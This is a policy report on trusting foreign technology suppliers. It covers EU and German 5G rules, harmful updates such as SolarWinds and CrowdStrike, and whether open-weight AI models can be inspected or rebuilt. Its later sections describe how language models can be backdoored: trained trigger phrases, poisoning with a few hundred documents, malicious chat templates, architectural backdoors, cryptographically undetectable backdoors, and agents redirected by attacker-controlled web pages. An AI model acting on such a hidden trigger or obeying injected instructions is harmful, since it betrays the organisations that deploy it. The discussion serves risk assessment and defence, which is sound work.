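The supply criterion covers a different danger. In one of the group's scenarios, trade sanctions cut off a supplier's equipment or updates, and the quality of its products then falls because it is struggling to deliver at all. British officials had a similar worry after the American chip rule of May 2020. Huawei could therefore score badly on this criterion because of a US government decision.

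Inspection is most useful for assessing product quality. In a footnote, the Toolbox cites the British evaluation centre's reviews of "one of the major network equipment suppliers", and names Huawei only as part of the centre's name.

The Toolbox does not weight its criteria or set a passing score. So one government could exclude a supplier with excellent engineering because of the laws of the supplier's home country, while another could accept the same supplier, and both could claim to be following the Toolbox.

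They also barely address attacks that don't need the supplier's help. The group acknowledged that a capable state would look for flaws in any supplier's products. In 2024 American officials disclosed that hackers linked to China had broken into several American phone companies. Some of the intrusions went through Cisco routers, so excluding Huawei wouldn't have stopped them.

### What the member states did

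The Toolbox isn't legally binding, as Eurosmart's *5G*, from a digital security industry association, points out. By June 2023, 24 of the 27 member states had adopted or were preparing laws that let them assess suppliers and restrict high-risk ones, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted report on Member States' progress in implementing the EU Toolbox*. But only 10 had actually imposed restrictions. (A state could have had good reasons not to, for instance if its phone companies bought nothing from Huawei or ZTE.)

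The Toolbox had avoided naming companies, but the European Commission (2023) concluded that Huawei and ZTE "represent in fact materially higher risks than other 5G suppliers", and that member states were justified in restricting or excluding them. The Commission said it had applied the Toolbox criteria and, in a press release republished by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, that it had drawn on "a broad range of available information". It did not publish each company's score on each criterion, so outsiders can't tell how much weight it gave to Chinese law, poor engineering and intelligence. It also decided to keep its own communications away from both suppliers.

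According to slides from ENISA (2024), after the 2023 review the EU wanted member states to impose restrictions without delay, include radio equipment, allow no new installations of restricted equipment and keep transition periods as short as possible. It also wanted them to take account of one another's decisions about which suppliers were high-risk. This helps small countries that can't investigate a multinational company themselves. However, ten governments could reach the same verdict based on only one or two investigations, which would make their agreement look like stronger evidence than it was.

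### Section 9b of the BSI Act

Germany's parliament added its rules on supplier trustworthiness to the BSI Act as section 9b in May 2021. The act governs the BSI, the cybersecurity agency that warned the public about Kaspersky the following year. Klaus Gärditz, a constitutional lawyer, concentrated on section 9b in his written evidence to the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, because it was so politically sensitive.

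Section 9b, aimed mainly at 5G, applied to "critical components", meaning IT products whose failure or misuse could seriously disrupt critical infrastructure. Another law also had to designate the product or its function as critical, so a sector without such designations had no critical components, according to the Bundesgesetzblatt (2021), Germany's official law gazette.

For a phone company that wanted to install a new type of critical component, the procedure went like this:

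1. The manufacturer gave the phone company a declaration of trustworthiness. It had to explain how the manufacturer made sure that the component had no technical features specifically suited to sabotage, espionage or terrorism.
2. The phone company notified the interior ministry, described how it planned to use the component and attached the declaration.
3. The phone company waited for two months, which the ministry could extend by another two. During that time the ministry could prohibit the component or set conditions.

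The ministry could refuse if the component would probably harm public order or security. It could consider whether a foreign government or its armed forces controlled the manufacturer, directly or indirectly, and whether the manufacturer had taken part in activities that harmed the security of Germany or its EU, EFTA or NATO partners. It could also consider whether using the component fitted the security policy goals of Germany, the EU or NATO. That last ground is broad enough to let the ministry reject a supplier because of a change in German foreign policy, even if nothing about the supplier or its product had changed.

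The ministry could also ban components already in use, and the grounds for doing so had more to do with the manufacturer's conduct. A manufacturer could count as untrustworthy if it had broken the promises in its declaration or made false statements there, failed to cooperate properly with security tests, or failed to repair and report vulnerabilities promptly. Defects that made a component easier to misuse could also count against it. In serious cases the ministry could ban all of a manufacturer's critical components.

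In its dispute with Vodafone Italy, Huawei claimed to have removed a remote-control function that was still there, according to Vodafone's internal papers. If a supplier had promised in a German declaration to remove such a function and hadn't done so, the ministry could have called the supplier untrustworthy without deciding whether the function was a backdoor.

The declaration is much less useful for preventing harm. A company acting under a secret order from its government would sign just as readily as an honest one, and the false statement would matter only once someone discovered it. The ministry also had trouble deciding what a declaration should contain. It set minimum requirements for the telecoms industry in October 2021 and revoked them less than a year later, in the Bundesministerium des Innern und für Heimat's *Allgemeinverfügung zum Widerruf der Allgemeinverfügung* (2022).

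### The 2024 agreement

In 2023 the ministry was reviewing critical components already installed in German 5G networks. A paper published by the Bundestag that year cites a Der Spiegel report that the ministry might ban a Huawei program for configuring and controlling base stations remotely. The magazine said officials were looking particularly at parts of the older 4G network that a software update could turn into 5G equipment. Such an update could make a part critical without any change to the hardware.

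The ministry never imposed the general ban that many had expected. In July 2024 it announced contracts with the three companies that ran most of Germany's mobile networks, Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica, which set two deadlines:

| Deadline | What the phone companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Remove all Huawei and ZTE components from their 5G core networks |
| End of 2029 | Replace the critical functions of Huawei's and ZTE's management systems in the access and transport networks, which link phones to the core |

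The first deadline is weeks away. It was the easier one to meet because the companies had already turned mostly to other suppliers for their 5G cores. The second covers software like the program Der Spiegel described, which could give a supplier control over a large part of a network at once.

The agreement leaves Huawei's antennas and base stations in place, so phone companies avoid much of the expense that American carriers faced. They also get two years longer to comply than British companies. But Huawei writes the base stations' own software. Replacing the management system limits who can send commands to the base stations, though phone companies would still depend on Huawei for fixes and have to trust what those fixes contained.

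Germany's remedy was also weaker than the Commission wanted. Breton (2023), in *Speech by Commissioner Breton on the cybersecurity of 5G networks*, said the Toolbox recommended restricting or prohibiting high-risk suppliers' equipment in both the core and the radio access network. Germany restricted the management software in the radio access network but kept the radios.

German policy has become stricter since. In November 2025 Chancellor Friedrich Merz said that Germany would not allow Chinese components in its future 6G networks. A rewritten BSI Act came into force the next month, with section 41 replacing the old section 9b. The interior ministry can itself decide which components are critical, after consulting other ministries, and can then prohibit them. Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, criticised this power. The power makes the rules easier to extend to new technology,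 but it also makes it harder for companies to predict which purchases the ministry might later forbid.

### The Commission's 2026 proposal

On 20 January 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the EU's Cybersecurity Act with a version that would make measures like those in the Toolbox compulsory. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Proposes Cybersecurity Act 2*, the new version would create the EU's first general framework for securing technology supply chains. It would cover 18 critical sectors, including energy and transport, according to a European Parliament summary.

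The Commission, or a group of at least three member states, could ask for a joint risk assessment of a supply chain. The assessment would identify the most important equipment and software, which the proposal calls key ICT assets, and the threats to them. A supplier could then become high-risk if the Commission designated either the supplier itself, because of a serious non-technical risk, or the country where it was based, as JD Supra's *EU Commission Proposes Revised Cybersecurity Act to Bolster EU Cyber Resilience* explains.

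Organisations in the critical sectors would have to keep high-risk suppliers' components out of their key assets and phase out any already there. Mobile networks would have at most 36 months to do this after the list of high-risk suppliers is published. Mondaq's *European Commission announces new cybersecurity package* reports that fines could reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Commission could also impose milder measures, such as outside audits, staff vetting or a ban on sending data to certain countries.

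The chief executives of 17 European phone companies warned that replacing equipment could use up money they need for 5G and 6G and disrupt their services, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026). The newspaper is Chinese state media, but the American removal programme showed that the costs are real. In September, member states suggested a more flexible deadline that would depend on the security risk, the state of the network and the available alternatives, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*.

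A study by SEO Amsterdam Economics estimated that the proposal would cost Dutch businesses between €290 million and €2.2 billion in its first year. The upper estimate is more than seven times the lower, so the study is better evidence that the cost is uncertain than that it will be enormous. The Netherlands China Business Council, whose members have an interest in trade with China, commissioned the study.

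The Dutch justice minister told parliament in June that the criteria and procedures for designating countries and suppliers weren't clear or detailed enough, according to Xinhua's *EU cybersecurity revision could cost the Netherlands up to 2.2 bln euros* (2026). The minister also worried about the economic, legal and geopolitical consequences.

Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026), citing Politico, reports that by the end of November member states had agreed to drop the power to designate countries because they feared economic retaliation from China. It notes that Huawei could still face restrictions. Under the revised plan, the EU would judge companies individually and could still ban or remove their equipment. Kitson's *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (2026) reports that Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, thought the EU would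 lose influence by refusing to name its adversaries. The Parliament must also agree to the proposal before it becomes law.

### Neutral rules and Chinese companies

China's government argues that criteria like these are country bans in neutral language. At a World Trade Organization meeting in June, it called "non-technical risks" unreasonable and arbitrary and said the EU could use them to exclude companies from particular countries, according to Global Times' *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese business community says proposed EU rules go beyond security needs* (2026) reports that a Chinese trade promotion body asked the EU to judge technology by its performance and remove the provisions about countries.

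The argument has some force. The only two suppliers the Commission named in 2023 were Chinese, and most of the signs of possible interference concern the supplier's home country. The grounds for dropping country designation don't help the EU's case for neutrality either, because member states that feared retaliation from Beijing evidently knew the rule was aimed at China.

But neutral rules can still affect one country more than others. The Toolbox criteria could count against an American supplier, since the United States can also compel its companies to help its intelligence agencies. An American supplier would probably still do better than a Chinese one, because its government faces elections and independent courts and has data protection agreements with the EU. A European company that makes equipment in China could score worse on the manufacturing criterion. It is unclear whether governments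 apply the rules this evenly, and they would be easier to believe if they published more of their reasoning.

Britain's experience with Huawei showed that judging technology by performance alone wouldn't solve the problem. A government that waited for proof might get it only after an attack, but a rule that needs no proof can also restrict an honest company, which then has very little to say in its defence. Mondaq's *Member State implementation of the EU 5G Toolbox*, which reproduces a law firm's paper, warns that restrictions on high-risk suppliers could lead to unwarranted exclusions and says that exceptions for national security need safeguards.

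Designating companies one at a time might be one such safeguard. The Commission would have to explain what made a particular supplier dangerous, and the supplier could respond to that specific explanation. But if the explanation relied entirely on Chinese law, it would apply equally to every other company in China, and enough individual designations would again amount to a country ban.

### Applying the criteria to a downloadable model

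The people who wrote these rules had equipment in mind, and above all equipment whose supplier stays involved for years. Some of the criteria would work for an open-weight model, but others would not:

| Criterion | Developer of a downloadable model |
|---|---|
| Links to a government, ownership and home country's laws | Applies as written, but interference has to happen before the download to affect that copy |
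| Place of manufacture | Has no exact equivalent, though an assessor could ask where the developer trained the model |
| Ability to assure supply | Hardly matters for a copy the user already has, but matters for new versions and fixes |
| Product quality and security practices | Applies as written, but an assessor has much less to go on |
| Control over its own suppliers | Applies, with training data and any earlier model it built on among the supplies |

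An assessor could judge a Chinese AI developer's exposure to its government in almost the same way as Huawei's, but would not have to keep updating the assessment for copies already downloaded. If China passed a harsher intelligence law in 2027, a model downloaded in 2026 would not become more dangerous.

The original German procedure would suit open-weight AI models badly. It assumed that a manufacturer knew its customer and would sign a declaration for it. A power company can download a model from a public website without the developer knowing, and a developer that gives its weights away has little reason to sign anything. If a declaration were compulsory, the power company might be unable to use the model even if it were safe. A developer would also struggle to explain how it knew that billions of weights contained no feature suited to sabotage.

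It would also be hard to say who the supplier was. Suppose a software company in Munich trains a Chinese model further on German engineering manuals and sells the result to the power company. The Munich company has German owners, so it would do well on most of the interference criterion, but any hidden behaviour in the original model might still be there. An assessor who judged only the company's ownership and home country would miss this. The assessor could also ask about the company's control over its own suppliers, which is a minor part of the Toolbox criteria but would become one of the most important.

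The rules would reach only some users of foreign AI models. Both the German law and the Commission's proposal focus on critical infrastructure, and the proposed ban applies to components in an organisation's key assets. It would almost certainly not cover a model that drafts a power company's press releases, but it might cover one that helps balance the electricity grid, if officials decided that a file of weights counts as a component.

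## Software updates as continuing access, and what a downloaded model lacks

A supplier that can update its product can change it years after the sale, for every customer or for only one. Governments that restricted Kaspersky and Huawei worried about this power. The developer of an AI model can't change a copy that a user has already downloaded. This makes users safer, but less so than they might expect, because they still run other software alongside the model, give it text from outside sources and eventually want a newer version.

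### How an update works

Suppose the maker of an electronic door lock connects it to the internet so that it can receive fixes. An update might go like this:

1. Each night the lock contacts the maker's server and sends its serial number and the version of its program.
2. The server uses the serial number to select a file to send back, if there is one.
3. The lock checks the file's digital signature, which shows that it came from the maker.
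4. The lock replaces its old program with the new one and restarts.

The owner does nothing to install an update and may not notice it. The maker's signature stops a stranger from sending a fake update, but it doesn't help if the maker is dishonest or if an intruder adds something to the file before the maker signs it.

A dishonest maker could send one house a version with a secret second code and everyone else the normal version. An inspector who bought the same lock in a shop would find nothing wrong with it. The maker could also change every lock after the inspector had finished. If burglars discovered a flaw, the maker could send the fix to every customer except one. After a burglary, it could send the normal version again, which would overwrite the evidence.

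### Kaspersky's replacement by UltraAV

When Kaspersky left the American market, it publicly demonstrated how much an update can do. The Commerce Department's ban was going to stop its updates on 29 September 2024, so Kaspersky arranged to transfer its American customers to Pango Group, an American company. Pango's president put their number at roughly a million, according to Axios' *Kaspersky offloads U.S. antivirus customers to Pango Group* (2024).

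On 19 September Kaspersky sent these customers an update that deleted its antivirus program from their Windows computers and installed Pango's UltraAV. Mac and phone users had to install UltraAV themselves, according to a TechCrunch report summarised in Slashdot's *Kaspersky Defends Stealth Swap of Antivirus Software on US Computers*.

Many customers were alarmed to find an unfamiliar program on their computers. Kaspersky had started emailing them on 5 September, and Pango Group's *Statement on Kaspersky U.S. Customers Transition to UltraAV* says that notices also appeared in the Kaspersky app. But SecurityWeek's *Kaspersky’s US Exit Sparks Outrage as UltraAV Takes Over Systems Without Consent* reported that no notification appeared on customers' computers before the switch. One email promised further instructions on activating a new account. In SC Media's *Kaspersky automatically installs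 UltraAV, deletes itself on US machines*, a customer who received it said it was still unclear how the change would happen until UltraAV "simply showed up". Some people said that UltraAV came back after they removed it and restarted.

Rob Joyce, a former NSA cybersecurity director, said the switch showed why giving Kaspersky such deep access had been a huge risk: "They had total control of your machine." He was right about the access, but any antivirus company with automatic updates could make a similar switch. The switch is weak evidence that Kaspersky meant harm. Both companies said they wanted to keep customers protected, which is believable because the ban was about to cut off Kaspersky's updates.

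Reading all of Kaspersky's source code that August would have revealed nothing about UltraAV, which had broad access to the same computers a month later. Customers had decided to trust Kaspersky, and Kaspersky gave that access to a company many of them had never heard of.

### The SolarWinds attack

An intruder can also use a supplier's update channel without the supplier's knowledge. Attackers put a backdoor into SolarWinds' Orion software, and customers received it in the company's ordinary updates. The attackers worked for Russia's foreign intelligence service, and many federal agencies used Orion, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021).

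SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* and Microsoft's *Deep dive into the Solorigate second stage activation* (2021) describe how slowly and carefully the attackers worked:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| By about January 2019 | The attackers had access to SolarWinds' systems |
| October 2019 | They tested whether they could add code to Orion |
| Late February 2020 | They compiled a working backdoor |
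| Late March 2020 | Customers began receiving it |
| From about May 2020 | The attackers broke further into the networks they had chosen |
| June 2020 | They stopped adding the backdoor to new versions of Orion |
| November 2020 | The security firm FireEye detected an intruder in its own systems |
| December 2020 | FireEye told SolarWinds that its updates were infected |

About 18,000 of SolarWinds' 300,000 customers downloaded an infected version, according to The Record's *SolarWinds says fewer than 100 customers were impacted by supply chain attack*. SolarWinds later estimated that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100 of them. In early 2021 the White House had counted nine federal agencies and about 100 private organisations, according to CSIS's *Lessons Learned from a Cyberattack*. SolarWinds had an interest in a low figure and based its estimate partly on a sample of internet records,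 but its estimate is close to the White House count. On either count, the attackers used the backdoor against fewer than one in 100 of the customers who received it.

The attackers could choose their victims after customers had installed the backdoor, which did nothing for at least the first two weeks. Microsoft estimated that the attackers then spent about a month choosing victims and preparing tools for each one. Leaving the other customers alone made discovery less likely.

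They also made the attack harder to find afterwards. An inspector who examined the newest version of Orion in August 2020 would have found no backdoor, even though the attackers were still inside some customers' networks. The stored source code would have looked clean at any time, because the attackers never changed it.

The SolarWinds backdoor was useless on servers with no internet connection, because it couldn't contact the attackers. But a rule against foreign suppliers would not have helped, since SolarWinds was American. The attack is strong evidence for what DHS argued about Kaspersky in 2017, that a foreign government could exploit a supplier's access with or without the supplier's cooperation.

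### The CrowdStrike failure

An honest mistake by CrowdStrike, an American security company, caused much wider disruption. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company released an update that made Windows computers crash. CrowdStrike withdrew it 78 minutes later, but by then the update had affected about 8.5 million devices, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many belonged to large organisations that provide essential services.

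The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage disrupted a quarter of the Fortune 500 and cost those companies $5.4 billion. All the airlines on the list had problems, according to Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024).

CrowdStrike let customers stay one or two versions behind on its main program, and some did so that others would run into any problems first. This did not protect them, because the faulty file belonged to a separate stream of rapid updates about new threats, which customers could not delay in this way. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that these files contain configuration data and no code. The company's automatic checker had a bug and approved a file with bad data. When the main program tried to use that data, it read from the wrong part of memory and Windows crashed.

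So a customer could have tested the main program thoroughly and still had every computer that was switched on that morning crash. Withdrawing the file didn't repair the computers that had already crashed, and Microsoft had to publish instructions for fixing them by hand. CrowdStrike promised to release such updates gradually and to give customers more control over when and where they arrived.

CrowdStrike meant no harm and began trying to fix the problem within an hour and a half. A hostile supplier could choose a worse moment, such as the first day of a war, and would have no reason to help with repairs.

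### Why downloaded weights are different

A file of model weights on a user's machine doesn't contact its developer for updates. The user can compute a fingerprint of the file, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered even one weight. If the fingerprint is the same a year later, the model hasn't changed. Two users can also compare fingerprints to confirm that they have the same file.

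This takes away most of what a supplier can do through an update channel:

| Through an update channel, a supplier can | With weights already downloaded, the developer |
|---|---|
| Send a hidden function to one chosen customer | Can't do so without giving that customer a file whose fingerprint differs from everyone else's |
| Change the product after an inspection | Can't change existing copies |
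| Withdraw protection or switch the product off | Can't switch off existing copies, but can stop releasing better models |
| Remove the evidence afterwards | Can't erase copies that other people have kept |

The SolarWinds attackers could look through a list of infected customers before deciding what to do to each one. A developer that wanted to sabotage a downloadable model would have to train the harmful behaviour into it before release, without knowing who would use it. The developer could not adjust that behaviour later if a user improved its defences.

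A developer that hid a behaviour in a downloadable model would also be giving the evidence to everyone who downloaded it, including foreign intelligence agencies. They could keep testing the same file for years as tools improved. How much this deters a developer depends on how likely those tests are to find a well-hidden behaviour, and current methods are unreliable. But the risk of exposure never goes away, and a discovery in 2032 could still ruin a company that released the model in 2026.

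Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, similarly contrasts a Huawei switch with a file of weights, which users can copy, run on their own machines and keep forever.

### Hidden behaviour without an update

A developer that trained a trigger into a model could still choose its victims after release. Suppose it released a model in 2026 that it had taught to approve any invoice containing a certain odd phrase. The developer wouldn't need to know then which companies would later use the model for bookkeeping. Two years later, somebody could send one of them an invoice containing the phrase. The company's own staff would pass the invoice to the model, so the attack could work even if the model ran on a machine with no internet connection.

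This is much clumsier than using an update channel. The attacker would have to guess which companies used the model and might not find out whether the trigger had worked. The model could also do only what its developer had prepared it to do. But although the file is fixed, the attacker could still choose new targets after releasing it.

The danger is greater if the model works as an agent, meaning it can use tools such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. When a model only answers questions, a person has to act on its bad advice, but an agent could itself send out a confidential file, or download and run a program. A user who lets the agent browse the web also gives it the outside connection that the weights lack, and an attacker who controlled a page it regularly read could give it new instructions every day.

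Isolation would help here, just as it protected the Orion servers that had no internet access. But people often want an agent because it can search the web and send messages, and isolating it completely would make it much less useful. They can still limit which files it may read, which sites it may visit and which actions need a person's approval. These precautions make sense for American models too, since an attacker's web page can also mislead a model that nobody has tampered with.

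Without an update channel, honest mistakes are also harder to fix. SolarWinds could estimate from its records how many customers had downloaded the infected versions, but the developer of an open-weight model often can't tell who is running an old version.

The problem is worse for popular models because people make many altered versions of them. In March 2026 Alibaba's models had more user-made variants on the model-sharing site Hugging Face than Google's and Meta's combined, according to an MIT Technology Review report cited in Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). If someone found a dangerous flaw in one of Alibaba's models, the developer of each variant would have to check whether the variant had inherited the flaw and, if so, persuade users to replace it.

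### Where outside access returns

Few people could run the largest open models themselves. Even at half a byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than an ordinary laptop's working memory. Most people who use the model will probably do so through a company that hosts it, and that company can change the model, its instructions or its price at any time.

A hosted service can also stop accepting customers. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reported that Moonshot did this three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, when demand exceeded its computing capacity. Once Moonshot released the weights later that month, other companies could offer the model too. Moonshot still kept some control over the biggest of them, because the licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement. If a British bank rented Kimi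 K3 from an American host, a dispute over that agreement could interrupt the bank's access.

People who run a model themselves usually need more than the weights. Some models come with their own program code, and the software that loads them may fetch that code from the internet. If it fetches the latest version each time, whoever controls the online copy can change what runs on the user's machine, as a vendor can with a software update.

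Software that loads models is supposed to get the user's consent before accepting outside code, but it sometimes fails to. CERT/CC, which coordinates the reporting of software flaws, described a flaw in Transformers, a widely used loading program from Hugging Face. Several versions downloaded and saved outside code before checking whether the user had agreed. Underhill (2026) explained in *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* that researchers also found a malicious model could make Transformers run an attacker's code even when the user had set it not to. Hugging Face is an American company, and these flaws are not evidence against Chinese developers. They show that flaws in loading software can expose a user to attack even when the model's weights are safe.

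A chat model also normally comes with a prompt template, a short program that arranges the user's messages and other instructions into the model's input format. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) showed that a malicious template can change a model's behaviour, including its use of tools, without changing the weights. Templates are much easier to check than weights, because a programmer can read them. In April 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million model files in one popular format, but they contained only 3,130 different templates.

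A careful user would therefore fingerprint every file that came with the model, not just the weights, because the other files are easier to tamper with. They would also keep local copies of everything and stop the loading software from fetching anything new.

### Dependence on the next release

Sharma argues that countries using Chinese models should worry less about backdoors than about their need for the next version. On this view, Huawei's power came from "being the supplier everyone must return to", and Chinese AI developers could acquire the same power by giving their models away.

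One of Sharma's examples is Ethiopia, where ZTE built a national phone network after offering $1.5 billion in Chinese state credit in 2006. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But the government had awarded the work without competition, and it lost so much bargaining power that it eventually split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei.

Ethiopia's experience shows that a customer can end up in a weak position without anyone planting a backdoor. It is weaker evidence that the network gave the Chinese government power over Ethiopia. Ethiopia regained some bargaining power by bringing in Huawei. Because a second Chinese company would have been little help against pressure from Beijing, this suggests that much of Ethiopia's problem was having only one supplier.

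Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over the past year, according to Xinhua, which is Chinese state media but was citing the site's own data. Downloads are a poor measure of dependence, though, because someone can download a model, try it for an afternoon and delete it.

If the developer stopped releasing new models, a downloaded model would still work as well as it did before, unlike antivirus software that no longer gets updates. A company that uses it to sort invoices might not need a replacement for years, but a company that uses it to find security flaws would need one much sooner, because attackers would have newer models.

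Most users could also switch to another developer's model. Sharma accepts that dependence is still "shallow" and says a ministry, for example, could retrain on an American model within a few months. South-East Asia's best-known regional models already combine American and Chinese ones, partly to avoid relying on either country.

Switching could become harder as organisations build their own versions of a model, write software around it and train engineers to use it. Chinese companies are also adapting their models and chips to each other. In 2025, DeepSeek released a model that used a data format designed for the next generation of Chinese chips. Chips from eight Chinese companies could run its latest model on the day it came out in 2026. But moving a Chinese model to American chips still took only days.

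Competition between Chinese developers gives users some protection. If Moonshot stopped publishing its weights, users could turn to Alibaba or DeepSeek. But an order from the Chinese government could stop all of them at once. Sharma noted in September that Beijing was reportedly considering export controls on the weights of the most advanced models. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping had called for open-source AI, but also for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster (2026) concluded in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government had not yet decided how to balance the two.

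Sharma's argument is persuasive about bargaining power between countries, or at least about where that power could come from in a few years, but less persuasive as advice to an organisation choosing a model. A power company that stopped getting new models would notice and have time to find another supplier, but it might have no warning if a backdoor in its current model helped someone cut off the electricity.

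Dependence also makes a backdoor more useful. Each release that users adopt gives the developer another chance to hide something in it, and by then the developer may know much more about who uses its models and what for. Still, a new release gives the developer far less control than an automatic update. Users can check that they received the same file as everyone else, test it for months while the old model keeps running, and decide not to switch.

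## Whether model weights can be inspected or independently rebuilt

A downloaded model doesn't change, so its user can spend months testing it, but it is hard to know what to look for. Thompson showed that reading source code can't prove a binary clean, and Wheeler's answer was to rebuild the binary with independent tools and compare the results. Inspection and rebuilding both work much less well for AI models. Few developers publish what an outsider would need to rebuild their models, and a second training run would produce different weights anyway. Researchers have found other ways to look for backdoors, and some do well in experiments on small models, but none can yet show that a large model is clean.

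### Training compared with compilation

A developer who trains a model starts with material that people can read and ends with a file of numbers that they can't, much as a programmer does when compiling. Each part of Thompson's argument has a rough counterpart:

| Software | AI model | How well the comparison holds |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Training data and training code | People can read both, but the data doesn't tell them how the model will behave |
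| Compiling | Training | Both produce the file that runs, but training costs far more and rarely gives the same file twice |
| Binary | Weights | Both determine behaviour, but engineers have much better tools for reading binaries |
| The older compiler that built this one | Older models that wrote some of the training data | Hidden traits can pass to the new model, but only under certain conditions |

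The comparison between software and AI models is weakest for source code. In a door lock's program, the line `if code == 9958, open the door` is a backdoor, and any programmer who reads it knows what it does. A model's behaviour comes from the combined effect of a vast number of training examples, so someone could read every one and still not know how the model would answer a new question.

Deliberate tampering may involve very few of those documents. Fedasiuk cites research by Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to put a backdoor into a model with 13 billion parameters. In a collection of a billion documents, that would be one in every four million. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Can Open Be Too Open?* that training data is too vast to inspect in enough depth, even with automated tools.

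A reviewer who found the poisoned documents might not learn who was responsible, because developers collect much of their training data from the internet, where anyone can post a document. Similarly, the British inspectors could find and describe bugs in Huawei's code but could not prove what the programmer had intended.

For most popular models there is no source to review. Alibaba's Qwen 3, Meta's Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3 all come as weights without the full training data, so this is as true of American and French models as of Chinese ones.

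### Training a model a second time

Suppose a developer did publish everything. An outsider could then try something like diverse double-compiling:

1. Collect the training data, the training code and all the settings, including the order in which the model saw the data.
2. Train the model again from the beginning, on machines and software that the developer doesn't control.
3. Compare the new model with the published one.

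The last step fails if the outsider expects identical files. Training adds up enormous quantities of numbers, and computers round the results. On a calculator that keeps only three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But if you add the two 4s first, you get 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. Chips that work in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order each time. The differences build up over a long training run, so two runs end with different weights even when both were done honestly.

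The outsider would therefore have to compare how the two models behave, which is a much weaker test. When Wheeler compared two binaries, a single differing byte was a warning even if nobody knew what would trigger the backdoor. Two models could give the same answer to every question the tester thought of and differ only on the trigger. Their answers would also differ in many harmless ways, because they are not the same model.

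Even if a retrained model matched the original perfectly, both could have learned a backdoor from poisoned documents in the published data. Retraining mainly tests whether the developer used the data it published and left the weights alone afterwards.

Rebuilding a model is expensive, but not always prohibitively so. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens would therefore take about 1.7 × 10^23 operations. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 117,000 hours, which would cost roughly $230,000 at $2 an hour.

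Larger models cost much more to train. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which it valued at $5.6 million. That figure excludes earlier research and experiments, but someone checking the result wouldn't need to repeat those. A government could easily afford the run, but DeepSeek didn't publish V3's training data, so an outsider couldn't have repeated it at any price.

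Researchers are also looking for ways to prove, with less computing, that particular data produced particular weights. Zingg and colleagues report that one approach, verifiable training, has worked for models with about a billion parameters but requires too much computing from the person doing the checking. Another approach runs the training inside a protected part of the processor, which generates evidence of what ran there. So far that has worked only for small models and for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. It also requires the user to trust the processor's manufacturer, which a Western government would be unlikely to do if a Chinese developer had trained its model on Huawei chips.

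### Backdoors that survive retraining

An attacker could also put a backdoor in a model's architecture, the layout of calculations that the weights plug into. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) describes an image recognition experiment in which researchers wiped all of a model's weights and retrained it on clean data. Afterwards, a backdoor in the architecture still worked 96.2% of the time, while a conventional backdoor in the weights worked less than 2% of the time.

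An outsider who copied the developer's architecture would also copy any backdoor built into it. A careful outsider could instead rewrite the architecture from a published description, without reusing the developer's files. A backdoor in the architecture should be easier to find than one in the weights, because an architecture is far shorter and programmers can read it. But in a user study, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an added component.

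AI models also pass through real compilers, which convert them into instructions for a particular chip. Childress and colleagues cite research showing that a corrupt compiler can add a backdoor at that stage, after training. Thompson's warning applies almost unchanged, because the backdoor would not be in the training data or the published weights.

### What fully open models allow

A few developers publish their models' weights, training code and all or most of their training data. These models include Apertus, Lucie-7B, EleutherAI's Pythia and OLMo, from the American research institute Ai2. Anyone can search the data for suspicious phrases, read the code that filtered it and test the finished model. They can also repeat part of the training and check whether the result is close to what the developer reported.

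These checks make cheating riskier, because the developer has to hide it from everyone who looks. But according to Zingg and colleagues, users still have to trust that the published data and code produced the published weights, and that nobody hid a backdoor in the data.

Publishing training data also makes a developer easier to sue, because the data often contains copyrighted or personal material. Some developers have responded by publishing most of their data and keeping the rest private. A reviewer can't check the private part, which could easily contain 250 poisoned documents.

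### The proof that some backdoors are undetectable

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, for some kinds of model, inspectors will almost certainly never learn to find every backdoor, even with full access to the weights.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. The company could sell this service to people who want loans.

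One of their proofs covers any classifier but assumes the inspector can only submit inputs and read the answers. The backdoor works like a digital signature, a code that only someone with the secret key can produce. To find an input that sets it off, the inspector would have to forge a signature. The proof also assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that some calculations are easy to do but practically impossible to reverse.

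Even with the weights, an inspector couldn't find an input that triggers this backdoor, but might notice the part of the network that checks signatures, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide. This matters for downloadable models because their users have the weights.

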